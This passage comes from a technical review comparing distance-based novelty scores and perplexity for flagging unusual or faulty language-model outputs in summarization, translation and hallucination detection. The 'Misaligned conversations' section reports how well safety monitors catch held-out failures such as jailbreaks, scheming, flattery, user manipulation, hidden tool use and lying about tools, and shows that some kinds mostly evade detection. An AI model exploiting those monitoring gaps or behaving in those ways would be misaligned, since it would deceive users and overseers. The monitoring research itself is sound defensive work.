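The logistic classifier was much better than RMD on CNN/Daily Mail inputs (0.997 against 0.828), and better on six of the nine translation sets for both inputs and outputs. In Ren and colleagues' plots of the summarization scores, however, the RMD scores for the two news collections fell between those for the BBC texts and those for the far-OOD collections, while the classifier's scores for near-OOD and far-OOD texts largely overlapped.

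The form of the two scores probably explains both results. Logistic regression fits one weighted sum of the features to separate BBC texts from web pages. If BBC articles have a recognizable house style, that may be enough to detect an article from any other source, and the classifier can ignore the hundreds of directions that only add noise. RMD uses every direction, so a difference in just one is diluted by the rest, but the score keeps growing as a text becomes unusual in more ways.

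Suppose the first of two dimensions reflects house style. BBC articles average 0 and web pages average 4, both with a variance of 1. The second dimension averages 0 in both groups, with a variance of 1 among BBC articles and 16 among web pages. A CNN article lies at (4, 1) and a chat log at (4, 8).

Logistic regression gives the second dimension no weight, because the two groups have the same average there. The CNN article and the chat log therefore both get a score of 8, while their RMDs are 17 and 76.

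A reviewer who only needs to know whether a text comes from the familiar source should try the classifier first. For a ranked reading list, RMD has the advantage of putting plainly different texts before slightly different ones.

### Where the two studies disagree

Hofmann and colleagues used the same summarization model design and BBC training data, but 100,000 reference texts instead of 10,000. They tested the same collections except ForumSum, which had been retracted. The results for Reddit and SAMSum were similar in both studies. The table compares the AUROCs for the two news collections.

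| Score | CNN/Daily Mail, 2022 | CNN/Daily Mail, 2026 | Newsroom, 2022 | Newsroom, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, MD | 0.651 | 0.690 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Input, kNN | 0.887 | 0.543 | 0.743 | 0.738 |
| Input, RMD | 0.828 | 0.814 | 0.930 | 0.917 |
| Output, MD | 0.944 | 0.627 | 0.933 | 0.874 |
| Output, kNN | 0.860 | 0.742 | 0.791 | 0.867 |
| Output, RMD | 0.958 | 0.934 | 0.962 | 0.974 |
| Output, perplexity | 0.424 | 0.417 | 0.665 | 0.529 |

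On CNN/Daily Mail inputs, kNN led MD by 0.24 in 2022 but trailed it by 0.15 in 2026. On the outputs, kNN trailed MD by 0.08 in 2022 but led it by 0.12 in 2026. Random variation can't explain these reversals, because the 2026 results for both methods on this collection had standard deviations below 0.004 over five different splits of the data.

The disagreement is mostly limited to this collection. On the others, MD beat kNN in both studies for inputs and outputs, except on SAMSum outputs in 2026, where kNN was ahead by 0.003. RMD's results hardly changed between the studies.

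The change in kNN's input scores probably comes from its settings. Decoding, which chooses the output tokens, can't have caused it, because the encoder computes the input vectors first. The vectors were probably similar in both studies, since MD, RMD and the classifier all gave similar results on these articles. Ren and colleagues used k = 1,000 and normalized vectors, but the 2026 paper gives neither k nor the normalization for its kNN baseline.

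A different ratio of k to the size of the reference set could produce such a drop. Suppose 2% of BBC articles closely resemble CNN articles. A reference set of 10,000 contains 200 of them, so the 1,000th neighbor of a CNN article is a less similar article, farther away. A reference set of 100,000 contains 2,000 of them, so with k at 1,000 or less, the k-th neighbor is a similar article and the CNN article gets a low novelty score.

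Leaving out the normalization could also matter, as it did for images. But kNN's AUROC barely changed on Newsroom or on Reddit inputs (0.944 in 2022 and 0.945 in 2026). Neither paper isolates the cause, which affects CNN and Daily Mail articles far more than the other inputs.

For the output scores, the two papers seem to use different kinds of reference sets. Ren and colleagues fitted MD to human-written summaries. In the 2026 paper's formulas, each reference article instead passes through the encoder and decoder, which implies that the reference outputs are the model's own summaries.

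The choice of reference text can change the AUROC a lot. Suppose the model's summaries of BBC articles differ from human writing by 0.3 standard deviations in each of 1,024 directions, and its summaries of CNN articles differ by 0.4 in the same directions. With a human-written reference, Mahalanobis distance separates the two sets of summaries with an AUROC of about 0.84. With the model's own BBC summaries as the reference, the CNN summaries differ from it by only 0.1 per direction, and the AUROC falls to about 0.56.

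This happens only if the novel outputs deviate from human writing in the same directions as the familiar outputs, but further. It is unknown whether CNN summaries do this, but the example shows that the choice of reference could cause a drop as large as the one in the table.

The larger reference set is unlikely to account for the difference in AUROC for Mahalanobis distance (MD). With 1,024 dimensions, increasing the set from 10,000 to 100,000 texts should raise an already high AUROC by only about 0.01.

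Perplexity uses no reference set, yet its AUROC on Newsroom outputs fell from 0.665 to 0.529, and it also fell on Reddit and SAMSum. The trained model, the sampled articles or the decoding must therefore also have differed between the two papers. Neither paper describes the decoding for summarization.

The two studies' AUROCs for perplexity differ even more on translation than on summarization. On IT texts, Ren and colleagues reported 0.343 in 2022, and Hofmann and colleagues reported 0.913 in 2026. Ren and colleagues trained their model for 2 million steps and decoded with beam search, keeping ten candidate translations at each step. Hofmann and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps and don't describe their decoding method.

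They explain perplexity's good results on translation by noting that a source sentence has few valid translations, so an uncertain model is probably translating poorly. But by that reasoning, perplexity should also have done well in the 2022 translation tests, where it averaged only 0.48.

MD and kNN are close in the 2026 translation results. Both averaged 0.710 on inputs, and kNN was slightly better on outputs (0.744 against 0.715).

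### Weighting tokens instead of averaging them

Hofmann and colleagues built their method, AP-OOD, to keep the information that all three distances lose by averaging a text's token vectors. They begin by writing MD as a sum over d directions,

MD(z) = Σ_j (w_jᵀz − w_jᵀμ)²,

where each w_j can be an eigenvector of the covariance matrix divided by the standard deviation along it. AP-OOD then replaces the plain average z with a different weighted average for each direction. A token with hidden state h gets a weight proportional to exp(β w_jᵀh), so tokens that lie far along w_j count more. The mean μ becomes a similar weighted average over all reference tokens. With β = 0 all tokens count equally, and with d directions and texts of equal length, the formula is MD again.

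The method learns the directions w_j from the reference set by minimizing the average distance of familiar texts minus the sum of log ‖w_j‖². The log term keeps the w_j from shrinking to zero. With β = 0, the best length for w_j is one divided by the standard deviation in its direction, the same scaling MD uses.

This solves the two-token toy problem, in which familiar and novel texts have the same plain average. Take w = (1, 1) and β = 1. A familiar text's tokens, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), have values 2 and −2 along w, and the weighting strongly favors the first, so the average is 1.93. A novel text's tokens, (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both have value 0, so their average is 0 whatever the weights. The squared distances are 0 for familiar texts and 3.7 for novel ones.

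On the four summarization collections, AP-OOD had an average FPR95 of 4.7% on inputs, compared with 39.7% for MD and 60.6% for kNN. The listing for the conference version by Hofmann and colleagues gives 5.9% for AP-OOD.

Most of this gain seems to come from weighting the tokens. With the number of directions unchanged, Hofmann and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 58.6% at β = 0 and 4.0% at β = 0.25. This is good evidence that averaging hides useful information in real articles as well as in the toy example.

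The gain on translation was much smaller, with an average FPR95 on inputs of 75% against 80% for MD. Single sentences have fewer tokens, so averaging may lose less information. The learned weights also don't explain a score well. Hofmann and colleagues looked at the tokens with the most weight and found it hard to trace a summary's novelty to just a few of them.

AP-OOD's extra computation over MD is small compared with that of generating the summaries. For a batch of 32 articles, AP-OOD took 6.6 milliseconds and MD took 0.5, while the encoder took 28 milliseconds and writing the summaries took 35 seconds. Scoring the inputs can therefore save nearly all the computation for texts that a user would rather not process, unless the outputs have already been generated.

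### Comparing methods with and without background text

The table shows average AUROCs from the 2026 study, with FPR95 in brackets. RMD and the logistic classifier used a background corpus of 10,000 texts for summarization and 100,000 for translation. MD and kNN used only the reference set, so RMD's lead over MD may partly reflect the extra data.

| Method | Background | Summarization, input | Summarization, output | Translation, input | Translation, output |
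|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD | No | 0.884 (40%) | 0.860 (42%) | 0.710 (80%) | 0.715 (84%) |
| kNN | No | 0.804 (61%) | 0.885 (39%) | 0.710 (80%) | 0.744 (81%) |
| AP-OOD | For tuning only | 0.989 (5%) | 0.964 (16%) | 0.748 (75%) | 0.774 (70%) |
| RMD | Yes | 0.933 (23%) | 0.975 (9%) | 0.792 (59%) | 0.791 (62%) |
| Classifier | Yes | 0.997 (1%) | 0.995 (2%) | 0.847 (55%) | 0.848 (56%) |
| AP-OOD | Yes | 0.999 (0%) | 0.998 (1%) | 0.883 (49%) | 0.875 (51%) |

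RMD clearly beats MD and kNN on average, but it is the weakest of the three methods in the table that train on background text. A user who has a background corpus should therefore compare RMD with a classifier as well as plain MD.

AP-OOD without background training beat RMD on summarization inputs but not on summarization outputs or translation. Hofmann and colleagues still used background texts to choose its settings, including β, by testing how well it separated them from familiar texts. Basic MD has no settings to tune, and they don't say how they chose k for kNN.

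RMD also needs more background text than competing methods. Its background covariance matrix can't be inverted with fewer than about 1,024 texts unless the user applies a correction. On Reddit and SAMSum, the classifier and AP-OOD were nearly perfect with as few as eight background texts.

The background probably makes these tests easier than many real uses. A broad web crawl is likely to contain news articles and forum posts, perhaps from the same sites as the test collections, so the background may include examples of the text the methods were supposed to detect. Text that is rare on the web, such as a new kind of garbled output, would be a harder test.

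Hofmann and colleagues warn that the choice of background determines the boundary between familiar and novel, and that good results on a few datasets may not carry over to others. A user could check this by removing one kind of text from the background, refitting the score and testing it on text of that kind.

### Decoder-only models

Chat models usually have no encoder, so Hofmann and colleagues also tested Pythia-160M, a small decoder-only model. They used its training data, the Pile, as the familiar text. Pythia generated no text in this test, so the table shows AUROCs for scores on its input texts.

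| Score | 4chan | Annual reports | Covid articles | Clinical notes | Twitter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.651 | 0.483 | 0.895 | 0.859 | 0.992 | 0.776 |
| MD | 0.353 | 0.547 | 0.755 | 0.757 | 0.979 | 0.678 |
| kNN | 0.393 | 0.594 | 0.706 | 0.756 | 0.815 | 0.653 |
| AP-OOD | 0.880 | 0.681 | 0.918 | 0.864 | 0.991 | 0.867 |

Perplexity beat both MD and kNN on every set except the annual reports. This reverses the summarization results. The Pile is far more varied than a collection of BBC articles, and a single Gaussian fitted to it may be so broad that posts from 4chan, an online message board, lie closer to its center than much of the Pile does.

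The test didn't include RMD, which would need a background at least as varied as the Pile. For a model trained on most of the web, that background is hard to identify. A user can avoid this problem by using a narrower reference set, such as good answers to one kind of request, instead of the model's training data.

*Rainproof* includes one test on BLOOMZ, a decoder-only model trained to follow instructions. The model translated text into English, and the novel inputs were in German, a language its developers hadn't specifically trained it on. MD had an AUROC of 0.66. The paper's own score, which compares next-token probabilities with those of a reference set, reached 0.71, while scores without a reference set ranged from 0.50 to 0.59. Using a reference set helped here, although no method worked well.

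BLOOMZ's training data probably included some German by accident, and German resembles other languages it was trained on, so the shift may have been small. Tests on larger models have mostly been about other problems, such as detecting unsafe responses or hallucinations. It is still unknown how MD, RMD and kNN would rank on text written by a current chat model.

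## Do high scores pick out the outputs worth reviewing?

The comparisons on summarization and translation measured how well each score detects a change of dataset. Researchers have also tested whether distance helps find wrong or harmful outputs, using human ratings, wrong answers, hallucinations and misaligned conversations. The results range from worse than chance to quite good, and much of the difference seems to come from what the reference set contains.

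### Human ratings of summaries

Ren and colleagues had crowd workers rate summaries from their BBC-trained model on a scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (good). The workers rated 100 summaries from each of four sources (BBC, CNN/Daily Mail, Reddit and SAMSum). Each summary's quality score was the median of three ratings.

Kendall's τ measures how well a novelty score matches these ratings. Ignoring ties, it is the share of summary pairs in which the summary with the higher novelty score has the lower rating, minus the share in which it has the higher rating. A τ of 0 means no relation, and a τ of 0.2 means the score puts 60% of pairs in the right order.

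The table shows τ for the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) and for two alternatives. The support checker is a separate model that estimates whether the article supports the summary.

| Score | BBC summaries only | All four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Support checker | 0.337 | 0.381 |
| Input RMD | 0.015 | 0.336 |
| Output RMD | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity and output RMD combined | 0.250 | 0.415 |

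Among BBC summaries, output RMD ordered only about 53% of pairs correctly. With 100 summaries, chance alone would typically move τ about 0.07 from zero, so this result is not evidence of a relation. Perplexity ordered about 63% of pairs correctly, so a reviewer whose outputs all come from one familiar kind of input would do better to sort them by perplexity.

RMD does much better on the mixed set because about three quarters of the pairs contain summaries from two different sources. The model summarized Reddit stories and chat dialogues worse than news, and RMD identifies those sources almost perfectly. It can order most of these pairs correctly without measuring the quality of individual summaries. If τ were 0.053 within each source, a τ of about 0.49 for pairs from different sources would produce the overall 0.385.

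This is still useful to a reviewer who doesn't know which kinds of input the model handles badly. But after the reviewer has read a few bad summaries of chat dialogues, the score adds little more, because it doesn't identify which of the remaining dialogues have the worst summaries.

For translation, Ren and colleagues measured quality with BLEURT, an automatic metric. Perplexity did better than input RMD on familiar sentences (0.309 against 0.147) and on all sources together (0.286 against 0.195).

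### Combining distance with perplexity

A distance and a probability can complement each other because a model can be uncertain for different reasons. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data, as when several answers are equally valid. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, as when a model trained mostly on English receives a text in a language it has rarely seen. More training data can reduce epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty.

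Ren and colleagues treat perplexity as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty and distance as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The two scores have different scales, so they add percentile ranks instead of raw values. If an output has the R-th lowest score among N outputs, its percentile rank is

PR = 100 · R / N,

and the combined score is

PR_sum = PR_perplexity + PR_RMD.

An output that ranks 9,000th of 10,000 on perplexity and 6,000th on RMD gets a combined score of 90 + 60 = 150. The method has nothing to tune and needs no quality labels.

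On the mixed summaries, the combination reached a τ of 0.415, higher than perplexity or RMD alone. On BBC summaries it reached 0.250, so adding an uninformative distance barely lowered τ. A linear regression with learned weights did about as well (0.422 and 0.235), but it needed automatic quality scores for a tenth of the data. For translation, adding input RMD raised perplexity's τ from 0.286 to 0.361.

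The gain comes partly because perplexity is less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Its τ with human ratings was 0.068 on summaries of SAMSum dialogues and 0.256 on BBC summaries.

Ren and colleagues also used the scores for selective generation, in which a system withholds outputs that are likely to be bad. They removed the highest-scoring outputs step by step and averaged the quality of the rest. For summaries, the combined score gave the best average rating at almost every step. With this score, they removed Reddit and SAMSum summaries first and left the two news sources intact until about 30% of all outputs had been removed. For translation, distance alone beat perplexity only after more than 65% of the outputs had been removed.

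A reviewer who reads fifty of 10,000 outputs uses only the top 0.5% of the ranking. Kendall's τ gives every pair of outputs equal weight, so it is a poor measure of how good the ranking is at the top.

Adding ranks also favors outputs that are moderately unusual in both ways. An output that ranks 100 on distance, the highest, and 20 on perplexity gets 120, while one that ranks 65 on both gets 130. A stock sentence that the model writes with high confidence could therefore drop down the list. A reviewer who wants to catch such failures can read the top 25 outputs by each score instead.

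### Wrong answers from larger language models

Ren and colleagues used models built for one task. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues tested distances on two general-purpose models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025). Their eleven datasets covered summarization, medical and general questions, school mathematics and multiple-choice exams.

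Their main measure is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). It rewards a score for rejecting bad outputs before good ones.

1. Reject the output with the highest score, then the next highest, and so on.
2. After each rejection, compute the average quality of the outputs that remain.
3. Average these values over all rejection rates to get the area under the curve.
4. Compute the same area for random rejection and for an oracle that always rejects the worst remaining output.
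5. Divide the score's gain over random rejection by the oracle's gain over random rejection.

A PRR of 1 matches the oracle, 0 matches random rejection, and a negative value means the score tends to reject good outputs first. For example, with four answers, two right and two wrong, the oracle rejects both wrong answers first. The average quality of the remaining answers is then 0.5, 0.67, 1 and 1 after zero, one, two and three rejections, with a mean of 0.79. A score that rejects a wrong answer, then a right one, then the other wrong one gives 0.5, 0.67, 0.5 and 1, with a mean of 0.67. Random rejection averages 0.5, so the PRR is 0.17/0.29, or about 0.57.

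The Mahalanobis distance (MD) of the averaged output vector had a PRR near or below zero on most datasets. RMD and robust density estimation did no better. The exception was GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, but even there the probability the model assigned to its whole answer was at least as good a guide. Using vectors from other layers didn't help.

This agrees with the result for BBC summaries. Each test used outputs from a single dataset, so a distance couldn't do better by separating out a source on which the model does badly.

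### A distance for each token, fitted on correct answers

Vazhentsev and colleagues repaired the method by changing both what they measure and what they compare it with.

1. Let the model answer a set of training questions, and judge each answer by comparing it with a known correct one.
2. Keep only the answers that pass.
3. At each layer, compute the mean and covariance matrix of the hidden states of all tokens in these answers.
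4. For a new answer, compute the MD of every token at every layer, then average over the tokens. This gives one number per layer.
5. Reduce these numbers to ten with principal component analysis.
6. Fit a linear regression that predicts answer quality from the ten numbers. In the best versions, the probability of the whole answer is an additional input or enters through a combination of ranks.

They fit the regression on training answers that they had left out of step 3, because an answer's distance comes out too small if that answer helped to estimate the covariance matrix. The RMD version also subtracts each token's distance to a background Gaussian fitted to tokens that the model generated for other prompts.

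Averaging distances instead of vectors keeps unusual tokens from canceling out. Two tokens at 3 and −3 in a direction with mean 0 and variance 1 have an average MD of 9, but their average vector has an MD of 0. Using tokens also provides much more data for estimating the covariance matrix. For example, 1,000 answers of 50 tokens provide 50,000 vectors, although tokens from the same answer are not independent.

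Token-level MD beat whole-output MD on every dataset except SAMSum, where they were about equal. Token-level MD usually worked best in the middle layers. Fitting it only on correct answers, instead of all answers, raised the PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA.

The table shows the PRR for Llama 3.1 8B. The middle column uses token-level RMD and answer probability in a regression trained on the same dataset. For the last column, the regression was trained only on other datasets.

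| Dataset | Answer probability alone | Regression, same dataset | Regression, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum (chat summaries) | 0.218 | 0.408 | 0.314 |
| MedQUAD (medical questions) | 0.356 | 0.575 | 0.304 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.277 | 0.353 | 0.122 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.598 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 0.405 | 0.816 | 0.681 |

The repaired method beat answer probability on four of these five datasets when its training data came from the same dataset. When the data came from other datasets, it fell below answer probability on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA. A version that combined ranks did better outside its training data, with a PRR that matched or exceeded that of answer probability on all five.

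The repair requires correctness labels, which an expert may not have. On most datasets, 200 to 500 labeled answers worked nearly as well as several thousand. Judging 200 answers to choose 50 others makes little sense for a single review, but it can be worthwhile if the same task recurs or a program can check the answers.

With labels, one could also train a classifier directly on the hidden states. Vazhentsev and colleagues compared their method with SAPLMA, a small neural network of this kind. SAPLMA did worse on all five datasets in the table, and its PRR outside its training data ranged from −0.10 to 0.24. Distance features therefore seem to carry over to new tasks better than raw hidden states do.

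The method adds a computational overhead of 5% to 8% when generating an answer, compared with 315% to 700% for methods that compare several sampled answers. It can also score individual claims within a long answer, which could help an expert decide which ones to check. On claims written by Mistral 7B, token-level RMD separated false from true ones with an AUROC of 0.647. A measure based on token probabilities reached 0.716, and combining the two reached 0.750.

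When the reference set is narrow, much of this added complexity may be unnecessary. Ordinary whole-output MD worked well for Mondorf and colleagues, who fitted it only to correct responses to the same problem template. It had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.80, compared with 0.65 to 0.71 for k-nearest-neighbor (kNN) distance with the same reference set and k = 10. In the examples they examined, answers with a low MD were mostly right, those with a medium MD tended to have small arithmetic errors, and those with a high MD were often badly wrong.

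When every reference text solves the same problem correctly, the texts differ mostly in names and numbers, so a faulty solution stands out. A reference set that covers a whole dataset also varies in topic, length and type of question, which can hide the same fault.

### Hallucinations

Kang and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty is closely tied to hallucination, because a model is more likely to invent content when it lacks knowledge. If distance estimates epistemic uncertainty, it should help detect hallucinations. Agnimo and colleagues tested this in 2026 with Mistral 7B and two Llama 2 models.

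The evaluation used four tasks. In one, human annotators had marked statements that a supplied document didn't support. The other three involved short factual questions, long factual answers, and questions about things that don't exist, where the right response is to say so. The table shows the average AUROC for detecting bad responses.

| Score | Unsupported by document | Short answers | Long answers | Nonexistent things |
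|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| RMD | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Improbability of the whole answer | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Neither Mahalanobis distance nor relative Mahalanobis distance did better than chance on any task. Each was among the five worst of the 46 scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model.

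Agnimo and colleagues suggest that hallucinated responses needn't look unusual, because they come from the same model as the good ones. That would explain an AUROC of 0.5, but not one of 0.27. They didn't investigate why the distances performed so far below chance, but their data suggest two possible reasons.

One is length, since longer responses on the document task contained hallucinations more often. For Llama 2 13B, the rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest. Averaging over more tokens tends to lower MD, so the distance may have been lowest where hallucinations were most common. Token count alone had an AUROC of 0.69, so a score that fell as length increased would get 0.31, close to MD's 0.27.

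The other is the reference set. Agnimo and colleagues fitted the distances to 1,000 training examples per task and don't describe removing bad responses. In the 12 evaluation sets, between 57% and 96% of the responses were bad. If most of the training examples were bad too, the distances measured how far a response was from a typical mistake. For example, Llama 2 7B correctly rejected the false premise in only 72 of 2,000 questions about nonexistent things. A rejection would then look novel even though it is correct.

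Reversing MD would give an AUROC of 0.73 on the document task, higher than the average of any of the 46 scores. But it would still give 0.50 on short answers, and a user without labels wouldn't know when to reverse it.

Combining MD with perplexity didn't help in this study. On all four tasks, the combination had the same average AUROC as perplexity alone, to two decimal places. The likely cause is that this study computes each new output's percentile rank against the training examples used to fit MD, whereas Ren and colleagues rank the new outputs against one another.

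With 1,000 examples and at least 4,096 dimensions, nearly every new output probably has a higher MD than any training example. Each would then get an MD percentile of about 100, which adds the same constant to every score, so only perplexity would affect the order. Computing the percentiles from held-out examples would avoid this.

### Misaligned conversations

A distance might be more useful for failures that nobody has seen before, since a classifier can't learn to recognize them from examples. Feng and colleagues built a benchmark called MOOD to test this. Existing safety classifiers may already have been trained on any failure that researchers know about, so Feng and colleagues trained their own, which they call guard models, on 85,164 conversations labeled safe or unsafe. They left seven kinds of failure out of the training data and used these for testing. A language model checked samples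 of the training data for the excluded failures. It usually found matches in less than 1% of the sampled conversations, and most of these matches were errors by the checker.

They combined the guard model with a distance or perplexity by adding the scores:

S = S_guard + λ · S_OOD.

They chose the largest λ that didn't reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught, so they needed no examples of the new failures. The threshold flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows the share of each kind of failure that the monitors caught with Gemma 2 9B.

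| Kind of failure | Guard model | With MD | With MD and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Hidden use of software tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |

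Feng and colleagues report that MD and perplexity together raised average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%. These averages include familiar unsafe conversations, about 91% of which the guard model already caught. On the seven new kinds alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%.

No method in the study reached 20% on the last three kinds in the table. The highest was 14.7% on hidden tool use, from a model that rated how well each conversation followed a set of principles. Nearly all of the insecure code passed, even though it comes from programming questions, which differ clearly from ordinary chat. A guard model trained to judge chats may not have learned to represent whether code is secure.

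The choice of vector mattered as much as the choice of score. The results above use the hidden state of the conversation's last token, with which MD raised average recall from 38.8% to 44.8%. When Feng and colleagues instead averaged the guard model's hidden states over all tokens, recall rose only to 39.3%. The guard model makes its decision from the last token, so training concentrates information about safety there.

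Calculating a distance takes less compute than running a larger classifier. A monitor built on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had an average recall of 36.7% with MD and perplexity, compared with 36.0% for a 32-billion-parameter guard model on its own.

The 1% limit on false alarms applies only to familiar safe conversations, not to harmless but unusual ones. Suppose 10,000 conversations consist of 9,800 that are familiar and safe, 100 with new kinds of failure, and 100 harmless ones in Swahili. The table applies the benchmark's recall and false-alarm rates to these conversations.

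| Monitor | Failures caught | Conversations flagged | Share that are failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 31 | 129 | 24% |
| With MD | 38 | 234 | 16% |
| With MD, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 38 | 144 | 26% |

At first, MD finds seven more failures but also raises 98 more false alarms. Most of those false alarms disappear once the reference set includes the Swahili examples, so the benefit of a distance depends on whether someone adds the results of each review to the reference set.

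### A review budget for 10,000 outputs

The FPR95 values from the 2026 summarization tests by Hofmann and colleagues let us estimate how much reading a novelty score requires. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are again novel, every method flags 495 of the familiar ones, so the methods differ only in how many novel ones they flag. AP-OOD weights tokens instead of averaging them, and RMD uses a background corpus.

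| Method | FPR95 on inputs | Novel outputs found | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | 60.6% | 39 | 534 |
| MD | 39.7% | 60 | 555 |
| RMD | 23% | 77 | 572 |
| AP-OOD | 4.7% | 95 | 590 |

With MD, about one flagged output in nine is novel, compared with one in a hundred in a random sample. The expert would still have to read 555 outputs and would miss 40 of the novel ones. If the vectors came from the summaries instead of the articles, kNN would do slightly better than MD, finding 61 novel outputs to MD's 58.

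The results behind these averages vary widely by source. If all 100 novel inputs were Reddit stories, MD would find about 98 of them. If they were CNN and Daily Mail articles, MD would find about 8 and kNN would find at most one. Picking 5% of those articles at random would find about 5, so MD would be barely better than chance and kNN would be worse than chance.

Finding novel outputs is worthwhile only if they are bad more often than familiar ones. Suppose 30% of novel outputs are bad, and distance is unrelated to quality among familiar outputs, as was nearly the case for the BBC summaries. If 5% of familiar outputs are bad, the 555 outputs that MD flags contain about 43 bad ones, compared with about 29 in a random 555. If only 0.1% of familiar outputs are bad, the counts are about 19 and 2.

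The same detector can be barely worth using or about eight times better than random reading, depending on how often the model fails on familiar inputs. An expert can estimate the detector's advantage over random reading by including some randomly chosen outputs in each review and comparing the share of bad outputs among them with the share among the high-scoring ones.
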